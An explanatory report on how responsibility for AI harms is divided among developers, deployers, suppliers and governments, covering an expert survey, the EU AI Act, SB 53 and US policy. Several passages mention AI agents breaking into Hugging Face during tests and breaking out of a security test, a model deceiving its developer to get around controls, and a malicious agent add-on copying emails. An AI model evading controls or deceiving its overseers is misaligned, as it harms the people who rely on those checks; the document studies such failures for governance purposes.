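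Something similar happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Many of these organisations had chosen CrowdStrike to protect them from attacks, so the safeguard became the shared point of failure. Hopkins and colleagues use this case to warn about AI supply chains, which have fewer established practices for releasing updates safely.

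A shared supplier can afford better security than most of its customers and can fix a jailbreak for all of them in one day. If a hospital moved to an obscure model to avoid depending on a large company, its failures might be less tied to those of other organizations, but it might also fail more often. Deployers that use a shared supplier can keep some independence by installing updates in stages and having a fallback that doesn't use the same model.

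### Safeguards outside the AI industry

Some organisations can prevent harm without seeing anything a person typed into an AI system. A DNA synthesis company, for instance, can screen its customers and their orders. It usually can't see orders placed with competitors, much as an AI company can't see questions people ask other companies' systems.

In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that DNA screening software missed many harmful proteins they had redesigned with AI. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to keep their function. This shows that screening can adapt to AI, though the researchers did not make the proteins, so they could only predict which would work.

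DNA suppliers don't always screen orders effectively. In a test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple methods to avoid detection while ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and received them from 36. The tests measured different things, but together they suggest that the main weakness is how few companies use screening software well, more than the quality of the best software available. A company that screens strictly pays for the software and staff, and may lose customers to one that doesn't.

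Organisations that maintain widely used software can protect the public from AI-assisted hacking by fixing flaws before attackers find them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to help them do this. Maintainers know their own code better than an AI company does, and can judge whether a reported flaw is real and whether a fix would break something else.

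Early access gives defenders a head start, but a patch protects people only after they install it. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of NHS trusts in England, many of which had not installed the patch. Finding flaws faster could make this problem worse by giving hospitals more patches to test. A good measure of the project would therefore be how many computers run patched software by the time attackers get similar models, though that is harder to count than the number of flaws found.

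Online platforms can label AI-generated pictures and videos by reading a watermark or a record of the file's origin. Unlike the developer, a platform can see how widely a video spreads. But the video may arrive without any mark if it came from a modified open-weight model or if someone copied it by recording a screen.

Platforms don't always use the information they receive. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record attached to eight social media services. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. One video is too few to estimate a general failure rate, but the test shows that viewers may not learn a video is AI-generated even when the developer has marked it.

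Labels can also mislead the people who see them. In two experiments published in 2024, with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi labelled some news headlines as AI-generated. People trusted the labelled headlines less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. These labels seem better at making people cautious than at helping them tell true headlines from false ones.

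### A hospital with an adapted open-weight model

Hopkins and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital in which a small change to one AI system leads to dangerous errors in another. Adapting their case to include an open-weight model shows which party could catch the problem.

Suppose a software firm downloads an open-weight model that processes speech and fine-tunes it to turn doctors' dictation into medical notes. A hospital runs the model on its own computers. The notes go into a patient record system made by a second company. A third company's tool reads the records and warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

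The firm then releases an update that makes fewer errors on average but gets some medical terms wrong when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis tool receives a note with the wrong symptom and gives no warning. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Doctors | Notes per month | Notes with a serious error before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the affected accents | 500 | 10 (2%) | 50 (10%) |
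| All others | 9,500 | 190 (2%) | 95 (1%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 145 (1.45%) |

The total number of errors falls by more than a quarter, so the firm may think the update is a success. If it tests the new version on 200 notes chosen at random, only about 10 will come from doctors with the affected accents, and about one of those will contain a serious error. The firm would need to test each accent separately to see the problem. It is in the best position to do this because it made the change and can hold back the update.

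The original developer can publish what it knows about the model's weaknesses with different accents, but neither it nor the hosting platform can see this hospital's notes. If the hospital rented its computers from a cloud company, that company would see normal use of its chips.

The hospital could also find the error. Before switching to the new version, it could run both versions on the same old recordings, if it had kept some with patients' privacy protected, and compare the results for different groups of doctors. Because it runs the model itself, it can keep using the old version until it is satisfied with the new one. With a closed model, it could do so only while the developer kept the old version available.

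The doctor who dictated the note is the strongest check after the update, because only the doctor knows what the note should say. If doctors corrected 80% of the errors in their notes, 10 of the 50 serious errors in the affected group would remain each month, compared with 2 before the update. A busy doctor who has come to trust the system may catch far fewer. Doctors would also need an easy way to report mistakes, since each might see only one or two and assume they were accidents.

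The record company can see the notes going into its system and the sepsis warnings coming out. It could notice that warnings had become less common for some doctors' patients soon after the update. The maker of the sepsis tool might notice the same change, but it can't hear the recordings and may not know that an AI system is writing the notes.

Hospitals can also learn from what happens to patients. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis prediction tool on the records of more than 27,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, a much worse result than its maker's figures had suggested. It was a specialised tool, not a general-purpose model. The researchers could find the problem because the hospital knew which patients had become ill. This kind of check is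 thorough, but it comes too late to help the first patients on whom a tool is used.

A single company that supplied the dictation, records and sepsis tool could compare all three and find the cause more easily. Hopkins and colleagues warn that it would have little reason to admit the fault, and that the hospital might be unable to reject one part without replacing everything. With separate suppliers, the hospital can replace one more easily but may not know which is at fault. It might cancel its contract for the sepsis tool, because the missed warnings appeared there, and buy another that reads the same faulty notes.

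## Whom experts hold responsible: a survey of 272 specialists

In the hospital example, the software firm, the hospital, the doctors and the record company could each have caught the faulty notes, but that doesn't settle which of them should have. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing each of 24 AI risks. They also asked who is most vulnerable to each risk and how much harm it might do by 2030.

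### How the survey worked

The study used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert first answers alone. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts can change their ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful colleague to sway the rest.

Saeri and colleagues ran three survey rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The 24 risks range from toxic content to weapons, job losses and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They come from a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

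Responsibility had three parts in the survey:

- obligation, or how far a party should take the lead in addressing the risk;
- capability, or how far it has the skills and resources to do so;
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

The experts combined these into one score from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They scored vulnerability on a similar scale, based on how much a party deals with or depends on AI and how badly the harm would affect that party.

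The survey divided the value chain into seven groups: general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, users, infrastructure providers (including data providers), governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) and affected stakeholders (people whom AI affects indirectly, such as a bank's customers).

### Who scored highest

The table gives the typical range of median scores across the risks.

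| Group | Responsibility | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developers | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Infrastructure providers | Comparatively low | 2 |
| Users | 3 at most | 4–5 |
| Affected stakeholders | 2–3 | 4–5 |

Governance actors also scored 4–5 for responsibility on most risks. Specialised developers were about as vulnerable as general-purpose ones. The middle of the responsibility ranking is less clear, because Saeri and colleagues call infrastructure providers' responsibility comparatively low but later list these providers with deployers and users as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

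The panel agreed most at the ends of the scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the scores were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. For vulnerability, 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 met this test, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The agreement at the top is probably real, because only scores of 4 and 5 are within one point of 5, while scores of 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of 3.

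### Responsibility without exposure

Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panel member who co-founded an AI governance company, said in TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* that one of the main lessons was that the most vulnerable groups were also the least responsible. Thompson writes in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* that a party with high responsibility and low vulnerability may lack the incentive to spend enough on safety, while a party with low responsibility and high vulnerability depends on others to protect it.

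The finding partly follows from the definitions. Affected stakeholders are defined as the people AI affects, so it is unsurprising that they score high on vulnerability and low on ability to do anything about it. The gap is also smaller than it sounds for developers, whose vulnerability score of 3–4 reflects lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation. One expert added that a developer's own staff are at risk from other developers' recklessness.

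This kind of gap is normal in other industries. Passengers suffer most in a plane crash, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Saeri and colleagues argue that standards, enforcement and liability make up for the gap in aviation, and that the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

### How the answer changes with the risk

The scores vary somewhat with the risk. Experts rated infrastructure providers, for example, as more vulnerable than usual to environmental harm, cyberattacks and weapons, security flaws in AI systems, and dangerous AI capabilities. The experts' written comments show more of the disagreement about responsibility. Saeri and colleagues published three to five comments per risk, chosen partly for their variety, so they show the range of arguments but not how many experts held each view.

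**Privacy.** An expert with experience on the deployer's side held deployers most responsible. The deployer decides what data to collect, how long to keep conversations and who can read them, and it can forbid the supplier by contract to train on them. The developer often doesn't know whose data it is or what the deployer promised those people. Another expert gave users little responsibility because most skip the terms of service and have no real alternative. That expert gave governments more responsibility.

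**Weapons and cyberattacks.** One expert also held deployers most responsible for these risks, because they hold the access keys, run the networks and respond to incidents. This expert held specialised developers equally responsible if their systems carry out cyber operations or help with biology or chemistry. For dangerous capabilities, another expert held developers of biology models mainly responsible, because they are uniquely placed to reduce the danger in their own field.

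**Overreliance.** A company that licenses a model from its developer can ignore even effective measures against overreliance, and one expert thought it would often have reasons to. In that case, the developer's measures would help only if the company cooperated.

**Job losses.** One expert compared chatbot makers to manufacturers of solar cells, who are not responsible for unemployed coal miners. On this view, a call centre that replaces its staff with a chatbot is responsible for retraining them.

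### Deployers first or developers first?

The general argument for holding deployers responsible is that responsibility should fall on whoever controls the situation where the harm occurs. One expert argued that security flaws are in the whole system, not the model, and that no system can be expected to secure itself.

The argument for holding developers responsible is that their choices affect every product built on the model. They select the training data, design and default settings, and are usually the only ones who can fully examine the model's internal workings. One panel member compared them to social media companies, saying that individuals are responsible for the falsehoods they share but the platform is the best place to intervene. Saeri and colleagues add that the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so one safeguard put in place by the developer can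 reduce several risks. Deployers and users may act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms.

These arguments mostly concern different harms. It seems reasonable to hold developers mainly responsible for dangerous knowledge, especially in open-weight models, and deployers mainly responsible for privacy and overreliance. A clinic, for example, can't remove virology papers from a model's training data, and the developer can't tell that the clinic keeps its transcripts too long. For unreliable systems, developers and deployers depend on each other. One expert held deployers mainly responsible for choosing a suitable system, but raised the developers' score because, the expert said, deployers need accurate information about what a model can't do and don't get it.

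Some of the disagreement comes from companies with two roles. Another expert pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both develop models and offer them to the public. Filters and account monitoring, for instance, are part of offering a model to the public. The high scores for general-purpose developers may therefore reflect work that the survey's definitions assign to deployers.

A few experts wanted users to bear more responsibility. One argued that if knife makers were more to blame for stabbings than the attackers, the makers would sell only blunt knives. This is a fair point about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't apply to a patient who trusts a wrong answer.

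Experts also disagreed about the role of governments. One rated them "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that a judge is not responsible for crimes, only for holding criminals to account. Others argued, in effect, that only governments can set binding standards or slow a race between companies. The two sides could agree on what governments should do and still give them very different scores.

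### How much the panel thinks safeguards would help

The experts estimated the harm from each risk in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm within five years for four of the risks.

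| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 56% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 57% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 61% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 42% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

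On these figures, all the extra measures together would reduce the danger from AI capabilities about as much as one added layer that fails 56% of the time. The panel was estimating the benefit of going beyond today's safeguards, which business as usual already includes. The estimate is loose because Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't list the extra measures. One expert may have imagined a few more tests before release, and another strict limits on computing power. The panel did not rate how well any particular safeguard works.

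Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% are systemic: concentration of power, inequality and environmental harm. This fits the view of Bengio and colleagues that layered safeguards help less with systemic harm.

The survey defined "catastrophic" broadly, to include more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. One expert thought AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. Another pointed out that a million programmers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would also count, even if society was better off overall. The scale had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

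It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. Vasco Grilo, replying to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post by one of the researchers (Slattery, 2026), asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk, not only AI. If not, he suggested, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. A panel member had raised a similar problem about biased medical tools that lead to deaths, since the harm such a tool adds depends on what doctors would have used instead.

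Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the numbers are hard to compare. Earlier research did find that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

The 18 probabilities also cannot be combined as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. A single AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Treating the probabilities as independent, at 10% each, would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 85%.

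### Who was on the panel

Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. People who choose to work on AI risk and volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than other AI specialists.

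Of the 211 members who gave a region, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. About 68% of the panel were men. Only nine members worked for leading AI companies and 12 for governments, while 102 worked at universities. Few members therefore belonged to the two groups to which the panel assigned most of the responsibility. Developers and officials might have known more about which duties are practical, though this doesn't make the ratings wrong. The survey also had no separate sample of ordinary users, whom the panel considered highly vulnerable.

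The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. As a deployer, though, the bank has an interest in how people divide responsibility between deployers and developers.

### What agreement between rounds can prove

Experts who misunderstood a definition in the first round could correct themselves later, and some changed their scores after reading a good argument. Agreement that remains after this process is better evidence of a considered view than agreement in a single poll, but it is not evidence that the view is correct.

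The experts' later answers were not independent, because everyone rating a risk saw the same charts, comments and summaries, and the summaries could be AI-generated. A misleading summary could have moved many of them in the same direction, much as two filters trained on the same flawed examples can miss the same things. The organisers also filled in each person's earlier answers in advance. This saved time but made it easiest to leave answers unchanged, so stable scores may partly reflect tiredness. More than a fifth of the panel did not complete all three rounds.

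More data would not settle every disagreement. Researchers can find out who suffers from AI fraud, but how much blame a cloud company deserves for its customers' actions is partly a moral question.

### Why a score is not a division of tasks

The experts scored each group separately, so developers and governments could both be rated "primarily responsible" for the same risk. The scores don't establish who should act first, who should pay, or who should step in if the other does nothing.

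A single score also doesn't show why an expert gave it. Suppose an expert gives a government 5 for obligation, 2 for capability and 2 for causal influence, and gives a cloud company 2, 5 and 2 on the same factors. If the expert takes the average, both score 3, but the government needs skilled staff, while the company already has the skills and needs a reason to use them.

The categories are also too broad for assigning work. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with a chatbot. Data providers and cloud companies are grouped together, although checking documents for poisoned data is a different job from checking who is renting chips. For the hospital, a high score for developers would not show whether the software firm or the original developer should test the dictation model on different accents.

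*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of its own project, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules. The panel never compared rules with voluntary action, so this is mainly the researchers' argument, though the experts' comments about competitive pressure give it some support.

In a survey published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked roughly 1,000 AI experts in the United States about confidence instead of responsibility. Just over half had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many doubted that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Experts can therefore hold developers and governments responsible without expecting them to do the job well.

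Saeri and colleagues describe how competition could cause a common-cause failure in developers and governments, the two groups on which the panel relies most. Competition gives developers a reason to cut back on safety and to lobby for weaker rules. If the lobbying succeeds, the government's safeguards weaken at the same time as the companies' own.

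## What laws and company policies require, and where coordination fails

Experts in the survey could call both developers and governments "primarily responsible" for the same risk, but a law has to be more specific about who must do what. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes furthest in dividing duties along the value chain.

### Three roles in the EU AI Act

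*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes the Act's three main roles. A model provider develops a general-purpose model. A system provider supplies an AI system, which may run on another company's model. A deployer uses a system in its work. Someone who uses AI only in private life is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act.

Every model provider must:

- keep records of how it trained and tested the model, and show them to regulators on request;
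- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

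For AI systems, the strictest rules apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants. The system provider must manage the risks, write instructions, and design the system so that people can supervise it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to supervise it, and tell the provider about serious problems.

An amendment adopted in June 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules.

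| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and education | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, the Act's obligations fall mainly on model developers. A company that builds a recruitment tool can already ask the developer for information about the model, but doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk rules itself.

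### When a modifier becomes a provider

Suppose a recruitment firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. Because this purpose is high-risk, the firm becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then help by supplying technical documents, explaining known failures and giving access for tests. It does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses.

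That exception gives companies a reason to forbid such uses in their terms. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 limit the benefit of doing so. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules with a disclaimer alone if its other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

Under guidelines from July 2025, anyone who changes the model itself becomes a model provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the change. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to come under the rules for model providers.

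The threshold is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and someone removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the modifier would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original compute, 500,000 times as many as they used. The rule spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it also leaves out the small modifications that did the most damage to safeguards in the tests by Hossain and colleagues.

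### The Code of Practice

The EU AI Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk only in general terms. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

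Signatories to the Code must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They have to test a model with the tools it would have as an agent, not only on single questions. They also set risk levels in advance, with a safety margin for testing errors, and must hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. The Code's safeguards cover several layers, from filtering the training data to releasing the model in stages.

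The Code also helps companies that build on a signatory's model. The signatory normally has 14 days to answer their requests for information, but the companies have to know what to ask.

### California, China and the US federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

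SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own safeguards, but requires them to keep their published promises. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a voluntary policy enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, counts three states with laws on such frameworks. OpenAI names the other two laws as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and says all three share core requirements that Congress should adopt nationally.

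China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers more of the value chain than SB 53. A national standards committee published it in September 2025 under the direction of China's internet regulator. It gives guidance to model developers, to those who build and run applications, and to users, and it discusses loss of control and the risks of open-source models. But the framework is not binding. China's binding rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public, and exempt models that a company only researches or uses internally. They might therefore not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in internal tests.

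The US federal position is harder to describe because much of it is secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order requires security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for a "voluntary framework". This framework gives the government access to such models up to 30 days before release, as Conner explains in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal website Lawfare.

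Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, so businesses that relied on them went without them for almost three weeks. In late June, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

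Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that it couldn't lawfully create one without a statute. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. A secret rule can still stop a dangerous release, but other companies can't use it to learn what safeguards the government expects.

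| Rules | Parties with duties | Parties mostly left out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model providers; providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Data providers, infrastructure providers, private users, most people who fine-tune models |
| SB 53 | Large developers | Everyone else in the chain |
| China's Framework 2.0 | None, though it advises developers, service operators and users | All, in the sense that nobody is bound |
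| US federal framework and model controls | Developers of the most capable models | Data providers, most downstream developers, deployers and users |

Other laws fill some of these gaps. For example, the November 2026 export rule requires some data centres to check their customers, and privacy law applies to deployers that handle personal data. Neither is meant to ensure that an AI system has enough safeguards.

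### What companies promise and what they pass on

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both California's SB 53 and the European Code. It defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in SB 53. For most dangers it sets three levels. For example, a model reaches the second level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives beginners meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

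OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and to write down why it accepted the risk if it does release one. It also promises to report incidents by the legal deadlines and to review its framework every year. Other parts of the framework are looser, since OpenAI only "may" ask outside experts for advice and its levels for harmful manipulation are still exploratory. The framework sets no duties for customers.

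AI companies' terms and policies assign some duties and risks to the people and businesses that use their models. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 required users to check answers for accuracy before relying on them, with human review where appropriate. They also limited the company's liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses that give the public advice in areas such as law and health care to have a qualified professional review the model's output. Meta supplies its Llama models "as is" under a licence that leaves most of the risk of using them with whoever downloads them.

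Some of this is reasonable, since a developer can't check every contract that a lawyer drafts with its chatbot. But whether or not courts enforce them, terms can also leave the last layer of protection to people who can't be relied on to provide it, such as teenagers in distress. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. That November, the company argued in response, among other things, that he had broken its terms by using the service without parental consent and bypassing its safeguards.

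Terms of use can't bind people who never agreed to them. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system has no contract with the model's developer, so the liability limit in the developer's terms does not determine what the developer owes the patient.

### Information that stops along the way

The first failure of coordination is that knowledge of a danger often stays with the party that discovered it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep some risks confidential for commercial reasons, they don't know about others, and some risks appear only when parts from different suppliers interact.

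Companies' public disclosures have not filled the gap. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored major developers on how much they disclosed about their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though this may overstate the decline in disclosure because the questions and the companies assessed had also changed. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and about how people used the models after release. A downstream developer would need this information to choose its tests.

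More documents would solve only part of the problem. In the hospital example, the original developer could publish its model's error rates for several accents, but those figures would no longer apply once the software firm had fine-tuned the model. The firm would have to send its own results to the hospital, and the hospital would have to send back the errors its doctors found. Most documentation rules cover only the first of these three steps well.

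### Duties without the means to meet them

A law can give a duty to a party that lacks the data or skill to carry it out. In 2023 New York City began to enforce a law that requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary of it. For a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

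The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because many may not have used such a tool, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. But an employer that wants an audit may depend on its supplier for the data. This difficulty is likely to be greater with a general-purpose model, which the employer can't examine closely, than with the specialised software in this case.

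Cybersecurity has a similar problem. Gardhouse and colleagues, citing the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy, write that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management to end users, who don't control the software. Hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to operate advanced cyber models, so OpenAI plans to reach them through security firms. TechInformed points out that this moves more of the risk of poor oversight to those firms. Security firms are better prepared than a small utility, but one careless firm could expose all its clients.

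### Licences that nobody can enforce

The developer of an open-weight model may have little power to enforce its rules on how the model is used. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from a leading military research institute, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it could do little to stop them.

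In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Before a model's weights are published, the government can deal with a single developer. Afterwards, it can still restrict access to chips or large cloud services, but that would do little about a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

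The EU's partial exemption for open-source models makes sense as support for research and small companies, but downstream developers may get the least documentation for the models they are most free to change. Williams and colleagues add a reason for caution about new rules, noting that verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm are surprisingly scarce. They think this may be partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

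### Agents made from several suppliers' parts

An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third party's tools. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a free add-on for AI agents, was secretly copying emails to its author. The add-on let agents send email through a service named Postmark, but the company behind Postmark had not made it. The first versions worked normally before the author added a line of code that sent him a copy of every message.

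No single party was well placed to notice the hidden copies. The model's developer could see at most that an agent had used an email tool for its intended purpose. The business had installed an add-on that seemed safe, and Postmark, the email service, saw customers sending ordinary emails. The site that distributed the add-on could have scanned each new version, but a scan might not have flagged the change because hidden copies are a normal feature of email.

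The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its parts. But it exempts most free, open-source tools, and many agents are not high-risk systems. Independent checks are also rare, and in the *2025 AI Agent Index*, Leon Staufer and colleagues found that the makers of 25 of the 30 agents they examined had published no results from their own safety tests.

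A system whose parts are sound can still fail in a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business. In Anthropic's offices, an improved version did much better than the first. At *The Wall Street Journal*, the same improved system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A test by the developer would not have revealed this, because the difference came from new customers who were keen to trick the agent.

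### Incident reports that come late or reach the wrong people

The main reporting rules have different deadlines and different recipients.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and national regulators | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
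| SB 53 | California's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | State officials | 72 hours |

None of these reports is designed to warn the victim. In July 2026, OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents nine days after the main break-in began. Requiring OpenAI to inform a state office within 15 days would not have helped Hugging Face close the gap any sooner.

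The definitions also leave out many near misses. Under SB 53, a model's loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. An incident that hurts nobody may still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that break out of a security test meet that description. In aviation or nuclear power, by contrast, such an event would be worth reporting even though it did no serious harm, because a similar one might.

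Deployers and users of ordinary AI systems have few reporting duties. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database therefore rely heavily on news stories, which cover dramatic failures better than a clinic's repeated small errors.

### Harm that is hard to trace

A person who sues usually has to prove that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose an AI system injures a patient, and the evidence suggests a 40% chance that the developer was at fault, a 35% chance that the software firm was and a 25% chance that the hospital was. The patient can't meet that standard of proof against any of them, even though one of the three was certainly at fault.

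Courts have some ways around this. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at the same time and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. It is uncertain how far judges would extend this rule to an AI supply chain, where the defendants did different things and some may have done nothing wrong.

Early AI cases have not established how to divide liability among the companies behind a product. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case continue, including a claim that Google was liable for supplying a component of the product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided what each of them owed. Settlements compensate families sooner,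 but they don't set precedents for other suppliers.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI get evidence and prove causation in court. A revised Product Liability Directive remains, and EU countries must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make both the manufacturer and the maker of a faulty component liable for the whole loss. A court can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it.

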